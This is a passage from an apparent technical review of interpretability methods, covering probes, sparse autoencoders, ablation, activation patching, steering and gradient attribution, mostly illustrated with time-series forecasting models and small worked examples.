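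Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general. The part-of-speech result should also be discounted somewhat, because the test removed 585 directions, and removing 585 random directions reduced accuracy to 56.5 percent. Much of the damage may therefore have come from the number of directions removed. The phrase information may also have mattered in earlier layers, as the researchers note. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, removing that information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 percent. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a probe can detect a property with high accuracy at one layer even though the model makes almost no use of it from that layer on.

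Probes sometimes find information that a model uses. In *Probing Classifiers*, Yonatan Belinkov describes how Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model's activations using a probe for whether a subject was singular or plural. The model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement. Belinkov concludes that probes can answer relative questions, such as whether a property is easier to extract from one layer than another, but that showing a model uses the property requires some form of intervention.

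Researchers also argued about how to interpret attention weights, which set how much a transformer draws on each position in its input. Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that people first took a high weight on a word as a sign that the word mattered to the prediction. Later experiments found that very different weights could give the same prediction, and that removing highly weighted words often changed little. Wiegreffe and Pinter then distinguished plausible explanations, which match what people expect, from faithful ones, which match what the model does. A correlational label is almost bound to be plausible, because the researcher picks it from a list of familiar quantities.

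There is also some evidence from forecasting that a feature can be among the most active in its layer and still have little influence on the forecast. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) trained SAEs on small versions of PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series, and multiplied the ten most active features by five. On series scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the forecasts moved by only about 0.03 on average. Yıldırım chose the features for their activity, not for their correlation with any external variable, so the result does not test labels.

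### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Another test of a correlational method is to apply it to a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with randomized weights. They then had a language model write an explanation of each sampled feature and use it to judge which highlighted words activated the feature. A high score means that the explanation predicts when the feature is active, as a good correlational label does.

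In many settings, especially with larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a version that gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is made up of sparse, recognizable elements, and that a random network can preserve them. A feature that is active for one word is easy to explain, and a network can produce one without training.

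They did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, whereas those in the random models mostly responded to only one or a few. They also cite two studies in which trained models did clearly better, one on small single-layer transformers and one on chess. They therefore claim only that a good average score does not prove that SAEs have found something of interest in a trained model, not that SAEs never do.

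The lesson that correlation does not show what a component does applies at least as strongly to forecasting models, because their inputs already contain trends and seasons. MacMillan and Ouellette found daily and seasonal cycles even in a copy of GraphCast with random weights.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the SAE, either by fixing some of its weights at random values or by keeping its feature directions close to random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on a test of how well individual features match known concepts. The directions kept "close" could still move considerably, because each needed a cosine similarity of only 0.8 or more with its starting point, which allows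 a component of up to 0.6 at right angles to it.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to count how many an SAE recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features while still explaining about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, which Mishra used on Chronos, recovered 43 percent. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features are not the ones that produced them, and a researcher could still find an external variable that correlates with each of its features.

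### Coordinates, yield curves and birds

Altmeyer and colleagues showed several of these problems in experiments that respond to Gurnee and Tegmark and then turn to economics. The untrained network mentioned earlier was their response to the map. They described 4,217 places in ten countries with ten columns of data, two of which were coordinates blurred by averaging the true values with random noise. They then added 490 columns of pure noise and passed everything through 400 hidden units with random weights. A linear probe trained on 3,374 of the places put the other 843 in roughly the right parts of the world.

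Their next example applied principal component analysis (PCA), rather than a neural network, to daily US Treasury yields, the interest rates on government debt of different lengths. The first component correlated strongly with the average level of yields, and the second with the gap between ten-year and three-month yields, called the slope of the yield curve. When the Federal Reserve cut short-term rates during the global financial crisis, the level fell and the slope steepened, and the two components reflected both changes. These correlations don't show that PCA understands monetary policy, since its components are just weighted sums of the yields.

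Altmeyer and colleagues then trained a small network to predict US economic growth from yields, with a bottleneck of six units. A linear probe on those units recovered the level and slope fairly well, although only on the data used to fit it. Adding one of the units to a regression of growth on past growth raised the share of variance explained from 15.8 to 20.3 percent, whereas adding the level and slope instead raised it only to 16.8 percent. The researchers chose that unit because it had the most significant relationship with growth, so the gain is probably overstated. Still, defenders of correlational labels have this kind of use in mind, and Altmeyer and colleagues suggest it as a possibility.

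Their main experiment used FOMC-RoBERTa, which labels Federal Reserve sentences as "hawkish" (for higher rates), "dovish" (for lower rates) or neutral. At each layer, they reduced the activations to 128 principal components and trained linear probes to predict consumer price inflation, producer price inflation and Treasury yields. They trained the probes on earlier data and tested them on later data, over five successively longer periods. Later layers usually gave smaller errors, but the improvements were slight, and the predictions varied too little.

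The baseline models predicted each series from up to ten of its own past values. The probes' advantage over them was not statistically significant, so the activations contained roughly as much usable information about inflation as a simple baseline could get from its past values.

For the bird test, the team wrote ten sentences each about rising prices, falling prices, rising numbers of hawks and falling numbers of doves. For example, "Consumer prices are at all-time highs" became "The number of hawks is at all-time highs". They compared each prediction with the probe's average prediction for random noise. A probe that responded only to prices should have scored the bird sentences about the same as noise, but this one scored the hawk sentences higher and the dove sentences lower.

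The team acknowledges that ten sentences per group are too few for a statistical test. The selection was also not neutral, because they wrote half of the sentences themselves and picked the rest by hand from ChatGPT's suggestions after sorting these by the inflation probe's predictions. Many of the bird sentences also use central-bank phrasing, such as "loose" policies and numbers that must return "to target". A few clear counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that the probe responds only to prices, but they cannot show how often it would be wrong on ordinary text.

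### What defenders of probing can answer

The bird test discredits the probe's reading, but not necessarily the model. Suppose FOMC-RoBERTa has one feature for "something is rising" and another for "prices are rising". If the two were always active together in the Federal Reserve sentences, the probe could not have separated the one that tracked inflation from the other. Altmeyer and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so divides the weight equally between two identical inputs. The resulting probe would respond half as strongly to a sentence about hawks as to one about prices, even though the model had a feature for prices alone. The experiment does not show that such a feature exists, but it could not have ruled it out. Training the probe on sentences about both birds and prices would be a better test.

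Altmeyer and colleagues would probably accept this, since they say they object to inflated claims about intelligence, not to probing itself. Their untrained network is also an imperfect answer to Gurnee and Tegmark, because its input included coordinates, whereas Llama-2 received only names and must have learned whatever it encoded about location in training. The comparison is much fairer for numerical forecasting models. A model that takes past inflation as an input has inflation in its activations even before training, so decoding it reveals very little about what the model has learned.

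Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used a stronger control for language models. He gave each word a fixed list of numbers based only on which words tend to appear near it, then averaged the lists for the words in each place's name. Linear probes on these averages explained 50 to 59 percent of the variation in coordinates, compared with about 87 percent for probes on the smallest Llama-2 model. With lists built for specific places instead of words, the figure rose to 79 percent. Much of the "map" can therefore be recovered without a network that processes the name.

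Llama-2 still had an advantage, but most of it came from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's true country would explain 96 to 97 percent of the variation. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2, compared with 0.06 for one of the word-based methods. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack internal maps, but his results suggest that the country-by-country shortcut Gurnee and Tegmark had worried about explains much of the accuracy of these predictions.

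Some defenders of probing say it was only ever meant to measure information. *Probing Classifiers* reports the view of Pimentel and colleagues that a researcher who wants to know how much information the activations contain should use the most powerful probe available. This view is consistent, and it answers the complaint that such a probe does too much of the computation itself. But measuring information does not show what the model computes, because all of a layer's information about inflation comes from the model's input and weights, and the layer may contain a great deal that no later part of the model uses.

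*More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) responded to earlier critics of Gurnee and Tegmark by changing the activations for city names in two smaller language models. The models became better at predicting words such as the city's country when the change brought a probe's reading closer to the city's true location, and worse when it moved the reading further away. This is evidence that the models use something the probe picks up. It does not settle whether they use location, because a change that brings a city's coordinates closer to Paris may also strengthen a feature that means "France".

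## How interventions test what a component does

According to the second position, saying that a feature passes inflation news into a rate forecast implies that the forecast would change if the feature changed. The direct way to test this claim is to change the feature and rerun the model. *PatchLens* (2026) similarly divides the field's methods into observational techniques, which show what a model represents, and interventional techniques, which show what it uses.

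Information can reach the last step before a forecast and still barely affect the forecast. In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave the foundation models Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 pairs of series in which an event in one was followed some steps later by a response in the other. The input included nine earlier examples from which a model could infer the rule. With a delay of 32 steps, a linear probe on the activation that feeds Chronos-2's forecast ranked a real spike above an upside-down decoy 99.6 percent of the time. But in a related test with the same delay, the event moved the forecast by only about 2 percent of the correct amount.

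Interventions on components all measure the same kind of quantity. Let m(x) be the output of interest for input x, and a the component's activation. The effect of setting a to a new value v is

effect = m(x | do(a = v)) − m(x)

The "do", Pearl's notation, marks the value that the researcher overwrites. The methods differ mainly in how they choose v, and a model small enough to work by hand shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model forecasts next month's inflation from the last six months, using three hidden units:

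h₁ = average of the first four months (the old level)

h₂ = average of the last two months − h₁ (the shift)

h₃ = highest month − lowest month (the range)

forecast = h₁ + 0.8h₂ + 0.1h₃

If inflation was 2, 3, 2, 3, 5 and 6 percent, the level shifted up by 3 points in the last two months. The units are 2.5, 3 and 4, and the forecast is 5.3.

### Removing a component

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution to test whether the forecast depends on it. The simplest version, zero ablation, sets v to 0. Zeroing h₁ cuts the forecast from 5.3 to 2.8, and zeroing h₂ cuts it to 2.9, so the old level seems to matter slightly more than the shift. But if inflation in the training data was always between 2 and 3 percent before any shift, an old level of zero is unlike anything in that data. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for studying models that score other models' answers, warns that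 zero ablation takes a model outside its normal range by construction.

Mean ablation sets v to the component's average over a data set. If h₁ averages 2.4, the forecast moves only from 5.3 to 5.2. The forecast still depends on h₁, but this series has a nearly average old level, so replacing h₁ with its mean barely changes it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. But the mean can be a value the component never takes. For example, a unit that is always either −1 or 1 can have a mean of 0. The result also depends on which data go into the average, a choice that *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) treats as a setting to tune.

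Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input, often one drawn at random, and averages the results over many draws. Every replacement is a value the component takes on some input, although its combination with the other components' activations may still be new. The effects tend to be larger than those of mean ablation. In a model like this one, where the forecast is a weighted sum, the average squared change in the forecast is twice as large, because the replacement varies as much as the original.

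Each of these tests needs one extra run of the model per component and per series. Testing all 8,192 features of one of Mishra's SAEs on 256 series would take about 2.1 million extra runs, so researchers usually test a selection. Models that draw random samples need more care. If the draws from Chronos have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the averages of two independent sets of 20 draws will typically differ by about 0.3 points even without an intervention. Using the same random numbers in both runs removes much of this noise, and comparing the predicted probabilities directly avoids it for a one-step forecast.

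A large effect does not confirm a feature's label, though people often read it that way. If ablating an "inflation" feature makes the forecast much worse, the forecast depends on the feature, but removing any heavily used component would have a similar result. A small change in accuracy can also hide a large change in the forecast. Suppose inflation turns out to be 4.1 percent. The original forecast of 5.3 percent and the forecast of 2.9 percent without h₂ both miss by 1.2 points. Removing h₂ moved the forecast by 2.4 points but did not change the size of its error, so it is worth reporting both the change in the forecast and the change in its error.

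### Patching between two series

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, usually one chosen to differ in a single property. It tests which components carry that difference to the output. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose two series that differ in one property.
2. Run the model on the first series (the source) and save the activations.
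3. Run it on the second (the destination), overwriting one component with the saved value.
4. Compare the new forecast with the ordinary forecasts for both series.

For the inflation model, the source can be the series with the shift, and the destination the same series without it: 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3 percent. The forecast is 5.3 with the shift and 2.6 without it, so there is a difference of 2.7 to explain. To compare components, a researcher can divide each effect by this difference:

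share = (patched forecast − 2.6) / (5.3 − 2.6)

A share of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the patch reproduces the whole difference.

| Unit patched | Value without shift | Value with shift | Patched forecast | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, old level | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0 |
| h₂, shift | 0 | 3 | 5.0 | 0.89 |
| h₃, range | 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 0.11 |

Both h₂ and h₃ rise by 3 when the shift appears, so a probe trained on such pairs could read the shift equally well from either. Patching shows that h₂ carries eight times as much of the effect as h₃. The share for h₁ is zero, although zero ablation made it look like the most important unit. This is because the forecast depends on the old level, but the old level is the same in both series and cannot explain why their forecasts differ. Patching's main advantage over ablation is that it isolates the effect of what differs between the two series,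 and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it in most situations for that reason.

Putting the shift activation into the no-shift run tests whether a component is sufficient to produce the response. The opposite patch, which puts the no-shift activation into the run with the shift, tests whether the component is necessary for the response. In the small model, h₂ has an effect of 2.4 points in both tests. The two results can differ in real networks, where one component may compensate for another or several may work only in combination.

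The choice of pair must account for how the model processes its inputs. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of short programs that differed in one or two places. They made sure that both programs in a pair had the same number of tokens, so that every position in one run matched a position in the other. Numerical series of equal length already match by position, but scaling can make values differ where they were originally the same. Chronos divides each series by its average size, which is 2.5 without the shift and 3.5 with it, so the opening value of 2 enters the model as 0.8 in one run and 0.57 in the other. The two inputs now differ in all six months, and a patch at the first month would seem to show the model detecting a shift that has not happened yet. Dividing both series by the same number solves this.

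Choi and colleagues used patching to find where information passes from one series to the other. They measured the response by its gain, which is 1 when the event adds exactly the right response to the forecast and 0 when it adds nothing of that shape. With no delay, the normal gain was 0.47 in Chronos-2 and 0.54 in TimesFM-3. They then took a run without the event and replaced all the activations for one series, after a given layer, with those from a run with the event:

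| Model and layer | Gain from patching the event series | Gain from patching the forecast series |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, layer 7 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Chronos-2, layer 11 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| TimesFM-3, layer 11 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| TimesFM-3, layer 12 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

In TimesFM-3, most of the transfer happens in layer 12, while in Chronos-2 it is spread over several layers. A second experiment supports this. When Choi and colleagues blocked the forecast series from using the event series in layer 12 of TimesFM-3, the response fell by 73 percent, and blocking it in every layer eliminated the response.

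Some patching results are guaranteed by construction. Choi and colleagues point out that the forecast comes from the final activations of the forecast series, so replacing all of those always reproduces the source's response. Large patches near the input have a similar problem because they nearly replace the input itself. Small patches are more informative. Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, studied a model that identifies speakers from recordings of vowels. For one misclassified recording, replacing the output of a single attention head raised the probability of the correct speaker from 11 to 79 percent. They repeated their experiments on a second pair of recordings, but two pairs are too few to establish how the head behaves in general.

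The most common error with patching is to generalize beyond the pairs tested. A unit that carries an upward shift of 3 points in two quiet series may do nothing for a downward shift or a noisy series. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and ways of altering the input could also lead to different conclusions. Heimersheim and Nanda explain some of this by noting that the same change inside a model can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. They advise computing several metrics, which takes little extra work once the runs are done.

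Patching can also test a single direction, such as one that a probe has found. Instead of replacing the whole activation, the researcher replaces only the part along a direction d of length 1:

a_new = a_dest + [(a_source − a_dest) · d] d

Dividing the effect of this patch by the effect of replacing everything indicates how much of the difference the direction carries. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) applied this test to language models, using prompts about short and long time horizons. The direction was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, so it would be natural to label it "time horizon". In one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, it carried almost none of the effect.

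### Steering along a direction

*Steering* adds a chosen amount of a feature to an activation during a forecast:

a_new = a + λd

Here d is the feature's direction and λ sets the strength, with negative values reducing the feature. Steering tests whether increasing or decreasing a feature changes the forecast in the way we would expect from its label. It doesn't require a second series, and it takes one run per series for each value of λ. In the inflation model, raising h₂ by 1 adds 0.8 points to the forecast.

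Scaling a feature, as MacMillan and Ouellette did with Hurricane Ida, multiplies its activation z by 1 + γ. This is the same as adding λd with λ = γz, so it has no effect where the feature is inactive. Scaling can therefore strengthen a response to a storm that the model has already detected, while adding λd with a nonzero λ can also create a response where the feature is at zero. *time2time* (2025) describes a variant that replaces the average and spread of each activation over time with those from another real series, while keeping the activation's pattern from moment to moment.

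The strength, λ, is the hardest setting to choose, and the usual error is to set it too high. A feature that normally ranges from 0 to 4 has no defined meaning at 40, and a big enough push in almost any direction will change the forecast somehow. Stating λ in standard deviations of the feature's normal activation lets readers judge whether a push is realistic. In long forecasts, a model like Chronos takes its own earlier forecasts as input, so by the tenth month the effect includes the model's reaction to nine altered forecasts. The effect at the first step is therefore the cleanest measure of what the component does by itself.

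### Estimating effects from gradients

*Gradient attribution* estimates the effects of many interventions without carrying them out. The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by the size of the planned change gives an estimate of the effect:

patching: effect ≈ (a_source − a_dest) · ∂m/∂a

zero ablation: effect ≈ −a · ∂m/∂a

The researcher measures the gradient on the destination series. According to Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, the patching estimate takes two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. This covers every component at once, whereas exact patching needs a new run for each. Gradients are therefore useful for choosing which of several thousand features to test with exact patching.

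The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line all the way from the old value to the new one. Suppose the inflation model caps the contribution of the shift at 2 points:

forecast = h₁ + min(0.8h₂, 2) + 0.1h₃

When h₂ is 3, its uncapped contribution would be 2.4, so the cap applies and a slight change in h₂ has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero, and so is the estimated effect of removing h₂, but setting h₂ to zero lowers the forecast by 2 points. This error is most likely for strongly active features, which may be the ones that matter most.

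Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, reduced the problem by averaging the gradient at ten points between the two values, a method called *integrated gradients*. For the capped model, ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 2.7 give an average gradient of 0.72. Multiplying this by the change of −3 gives an estimated effect of −2.16, close to the true −2. In the small language model they studied, the simple estimate was accurate for most SAE features but too low in some early layers, where the averaged estimate was much better.

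A researcher also has to multiply each activation by its gradient before averaging over the series. Suppose a feature is active on one of 100 series, with an activation of 10, and the forecast's gradient with respect to the feature is 1 on that series and 0 on the others. The average of the products is 0.1, but the product of the averages is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is a hundred times too small. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) derives the general result that, for rarely active features, the product of averages can leave out more than it includes.

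### Testing a proposed algorithm

An *interchange intervention* swaps an activation between two runs, as patching does, and many researchers use the two names interchangeably. The separate name is most useful when the swap tests an explicit algorithm. The researcher proposes the steps the model follows, matches each intermediate quantity to a component, and works out what the forecast should be after a swap. If the model follows the algorithm, its forecast should match this prediction.

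Two explanations of h₂ fit the patching result fairly well. Either h₂ holds the size of the shift and the model adds 0.8 of it to the old level, or h₂ holds the new level and the model forecasts that level. For the pair above, the first explanation predicts a patched forecast of 2.5 + 2.4 = 4.9 and the second predicts 5.5. The model gave 5.0. Both explanations predict a large rise, so checking only for a response to the shift would not distinguish them.

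A different source series can show whether h₂ holds the shift or the new level. The series 6, 7, 6, 7, 4 and 5 percent has an old level of 6.5, a new level of 4.5 and a shift of −2. We put its h₂ into the run on the flat series, whose old level is 2.5. If h₂ holds the shift, the forecast should fall to 2.5 − 1.6 = 0.9. If it holds the new level, the forecast should rise to 4.5. The model forecasts 1.0, so the first explanation is right apart from 0.1, which comes from the range unit it leaves out.

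Few other tests come as close to showing that a component does a stated job. The test takes more thought than computing time, because someone has to write down the algorithm and decide which component holds each quantity. The number of runs also grows quickly, since 100 series make 9,900 ordered pairs. For a model that picks a category, the score can be the share of swaps in which the output exactly matches the algorithm's prediction. Numerical forecasts need a tolerance or an average error, and a loose tolerance will let a wrong algorithm pass. The typical mistake is to test only pairs for which the rival explanations make the same prediction, as they nearly did for the first pair. A good score also does not rule out other algorithms that make the same predictions.

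### Two baselines for ablating an SAE feature

SAE features need separate treatment, because they are not part of the original model. In the notation used earlier, with e for the reconstruction error,

a = â + e = Dz + c + e

To ablate feature j, the researcher sets zⱼ to zero, which subtracts zⱼdⱼ from the reconstruction â, where dⱼ is the feature's direction. Zero is a natural choice because an SAE feature is at zero whenever it is inactive. The rest of the model then computes a forecast from â − zⱼdⱼ, which differs from the original activation by lacking both the feature's contribution and the reconstruction error e.

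Let g be the forecast score that results from a given activation, for instance the CRPS. Comparing the ablated run with the untouched model gives

g(â − zⱼdⱼ) − g(a) = [g(â − zⱼdⱼ) − g(â)] + [g(â) − g(a)]

The first bracket is the effect of removing the feature. The second is the damage from passing the activation through the SAE, which is the same for every feature. If the researcher compares the ablated run with the full reconstruction instead, only the first bracket remains.

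Suppose that the CRPS is 0.50 for the untouched model and 0.80 with the full reconstruction. The two baselines then give very different results for three features:

| Feature removed | CRPS after removal | Change from untouched model | Change from full reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | +0.32 | +0.02 |
| B | 0.95 | +0.45 | +0.15 |
| C | 0.78 | +0.28 | −0.02 |

All three features seem important when measured against the untouched model, and A seems about 70 percent as important as B. When measured against the reconstruction, A matters about an eighth as much as B, and removing C slightly improves the forecast. If the untouched model is the baseline, a poor SAE can make every feature look necessary, including features that do nothing. Mishra's formula for Chronos subtracts the original CRPS from the ablated one, so the result includes the reconstruction error. Liu and Xie instead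 subtracted the loss under the full reconstruction.

The error is often too large to ignore. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, it accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations. When they removed the error from the activations that pass between layers, the language model's performance dropped severely.

Subtracting the reconstruction score removes the loss that the reconstruction error adds directly, but the error can still change a feature's measured effect. Suppose the outcome and the untouched forecast are both 3.0, and the reconstruction moves the forecast to 3.6. Removing a feature raises the forecast by 0.2 in either case. Starting from the untouched forecast, the squared error rises from 0 to 0.04. Starting from the reconstruction, it rises from 0.36 to 0.64, an increase of 0.28. That increase is seven times as large for the same change in the forecast,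 so the change in the forecast is more reliable here than the change in loss.

A third option avoids most of the problem by leaving the error in place. The researcher subtracts the feature from the original activation and compares g(a − zⱼdⱼ) with g(a). Both runs include e, so the untouched model is the right baseline. Marks and colleagues kept the error in their model, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) subtracts features directly from the activation, and Liu and Xie used the same subtraction as a check. However, e may still contain some of the information that the feature carried, in which case the measured effect would be too small.

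### Controls

A change in the forecast counts as evidence for a label only if other interventions of the same size would not have produced it. The most common comparison is with random directions. If removing a feature changes the activation by a vector of length 2, the control applies changes of the same length in many random directions, one at a time, and the feature's effect should exceed nearly all of theirs. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) applied this standard to a measure of how two components interact in language models. In 180 of 185 runs, the predicted interaction did better on that measure than 95 percent of random directions.

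Random directions are a weak baseline, however. If the forecast depends linearly on the 1,024 numbers in a Chronos activation, a random direction typically has only about 1/√1,024, or 3 percent, of the effect of the most influential direction, so almost any direction that the model uses will have a larger effect than a random one. A stricter comparison uses other features of the same SAE, or the difference between the activations for two arbitrary series, scaled to the same length.

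A labeled feature can be compared fairly with another feature only if the two are active about equally often. A feature that is active on half of all series has many more chances to affect the average forecast than one that is active on 1 percent. Liu and Xie paired each feature that matched a physical pattern with one that matched it less well, and required the two activation rates to be within a factor of 1.4. If the labeled feature has the larger effect, its activation rate cannot be the main reason. Matching their typical activation strength as well would make the comparison fairer.

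A *dose-response curve* plots the forecast against the strength of the intervention. For the shift unit, pushes of −2, −1, 1 and 2 should move the inflation forecast by −1.6, −0.8, 0.8 and 1.6 points. A straight line alone is weak evidence, because a smooth model responds in a nearly straight line to a small push in any direction. The slope is more informative if the researcher predicted its sign and rough size beforehand. The point where the line bends or reverses shows how far the feature can be pushed before the results stop being meaningful.

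Researchers should also choose features on one set of series and measure their effects on another. With 8,192 candidates, the largest effect in a sample will be partly luck. Marks and colleagues tested their sets of features on held-out sentences. Time series need more separation, because two 512-month windows that start a month apart share 511 values, so one is hardly a new test of features chosen on the other. Holding out whole series, or a later period with a gap before it, is safer.

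The last control checks outputs that should not change. If h₂ handles level shifts, removing it should change the forecast for the series with a shift but not the forecast for the flat series. Removing it lowers the first forecast from 5.3 to 2.9 and leaves the second at 2.6. Removing h₃ lowers both, by 0.4 and 0.1, so h₃ is not specific to shifts. Choi and colleagues ran a similar check by patching in activations from runs with the upside-down decoy, which had never preceded a response in the examples. These patches should have had no effect, but some did, so some of the activity that patching transferred was not specific to the real event.

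## What interventions leave undetermined

Suppose a model's forecast is the larger of two identical units:

forecast = max(h₁, h₂)

Both units are at 3, so the forecast is 3. Setting only h₁ to zero leaves the forecast at 3 because h₂ is still at 3, and setting only h₂ to zero gives the same result. Setting both to zero takes the forecast to 0. A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the forecast depends only on these two units.

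Every measurement in that experiment is correct. The mistake is to infer that the model does not use the unit because removing it changed nothing. That follows only if no other unit can take over. The third position generalizes this point. An intervention shows the effect of one edit, on certain inputs, under one rule for how the rest of the model may respond. A claim about how the model works also needs assumptions, and researchers should state them and test the ones they can.

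### Backups and dependencies

The result of patching this pair of units depends on which run is patched. In a second series, both units are at 1 and the forecast is 1. Setting either unit to 3 in that run raises the forecast to 3, which is the whole difference between the two series' forecasts. Setting either unit to 1 in the original run changes nothing. Each unit is therefore sufficient for the higher forecast but not necessary. The two tests agreed in the earlier inflation model only because its forecast was a weighted sum.

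Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the gap between the two tests is an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. Let Y(r, c) be the forecast when the rest of the model (here the other unit) is at r and the component is at c. Then

interaction = Y(3, 3) − Y(1, 3) − Y(3, 1) + Y(1, 1) = 3 − 3 − 3 + 1 = −2

The necessity result always equals the sufficiency result plus this interaction, so here it is 2 − 2 = 0. If the forecast were the smaller of the two units' values, the interaction would be +2, so inserting one 3 would do nothing and removing one would eliminate the whole effect.

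They also prove that the interaction's size cannot exceed the product of how far the component's activation moves between the two inputs, how far everything that bypasses the component moves, and how sharply the later layers curve. Interactions should therefore be small when the inputs are nearly the same. In GPT-2 small, the two tests ranked the attention heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996) when the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. In GPT-2 medium, on the name-completion task from Munigety's experiment, the rank correlation was as low as 0.15. Using closely matched inputs does not fully solve the problem, because some heads contribute only when the inputs differ more.

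Other researchers had mapped 26 attention heads involved in this task in GPT-2 small, including "name movers", which copy the right name to the output, and backups for them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured effects on the logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's. Inserting the strongest name mover's activation had an effect of 2.58, the largest of any head, but removing it had an effect of only 0.29, which ranked twelfth. One backup head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were removed. Removing all 144 heads lowered the log ratio by 3.68, less than the drop of about 4.8 from removing only the 26, because the other heads favor the right name when the 26 are intact and the wrong name when they are removed.

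Testing every combination of features would settle such cases, but there are too many to test. One of Mishra's SAEs for Chronos has 8,192 features, which already makes about 34 million pairs.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues use a chatbot that refuses harmful requests to show what each rung of Pearl's ladder can support. For an "inflation" feature in a forecaster, the same scheme looks like this:

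| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: the feature tracks inflation | Inflation is decodable at this layer | Whether the model uses it there |
| Intervention: changing the feature moves the average forecast | This edit changes forecasts under the tested conditions | Whether other routes exist, and whether the effect holds on other data |
| Counterfactual: on one series, a given change would have altered the forecast | A claim about that one forecast | Other series, unless a model of the mechanism covers them |

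For the last row, researchers usually want to know something like what the model would have forecast if it had not registered the rise in inflation. Rerunning the forecaster with one number in the series changed is easy, but this question doesn't specify what to edit. Researchers have to decide which activations represent the rise, what to replace them with and which later components may respond. Joshi and colleagues consider such counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data.

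Evidence *identifies* an answer if it rules out the alternatives. If growth and inflation always move together in the test series, no experiment on those series can show which of the two a feature responds to.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state such conditions, as economists do when they claim to have measured a causal effect. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". A large patching effect validates a component in the sense that patching it changed something. To conclude that the component is the mechanism, a researcher must also assume that the tested components cover all the routes to the output, that the patch did not open a new route, and that the output measure captures the behavior of interest. The first assumption fails in the two-unit model. The third would fail if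 a feature controlled the spread of a forecast and the researcher measured only the RMSE of the forecast's centre.

Claims about SAE features need further assumptions, for example that the SAE has found the model's own units rather than one of many possible ways to divide up its activations. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model.

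They propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in the main text, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They found that none of the ten prominent papers they selected had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Eight at least partly treated a validation score as if it settled the causal question.

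Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 papers in a second audit had a section disclosing its assumptions. This adds little, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details and often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. The main argument for disclosure is logical and does not depend on how many papers fall short. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the new sections could turn into boilerplate.

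### What patching one component at a time can miss

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan work out which explanations an experiment could tell apart, whatever its results. Their simplest case has two components, A and B, with activations a and b. A feeds B through an affine connection, meaning that b is a multiple of a plus a constant. Suppose b = 0.5a + 1, and that a and b are both 2 in the unaltered run. Here are two possible explanations of the forecast:

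explanation 1: forecast = a + b

explanation 2: forecast = a + b + (a − 2)(b − 0.5a − 1)

| Intervention | a | b | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch A and let B recompute | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Patch B | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Patch A and hold B at 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Patch both | 4 | 5 | 9 | 13 |

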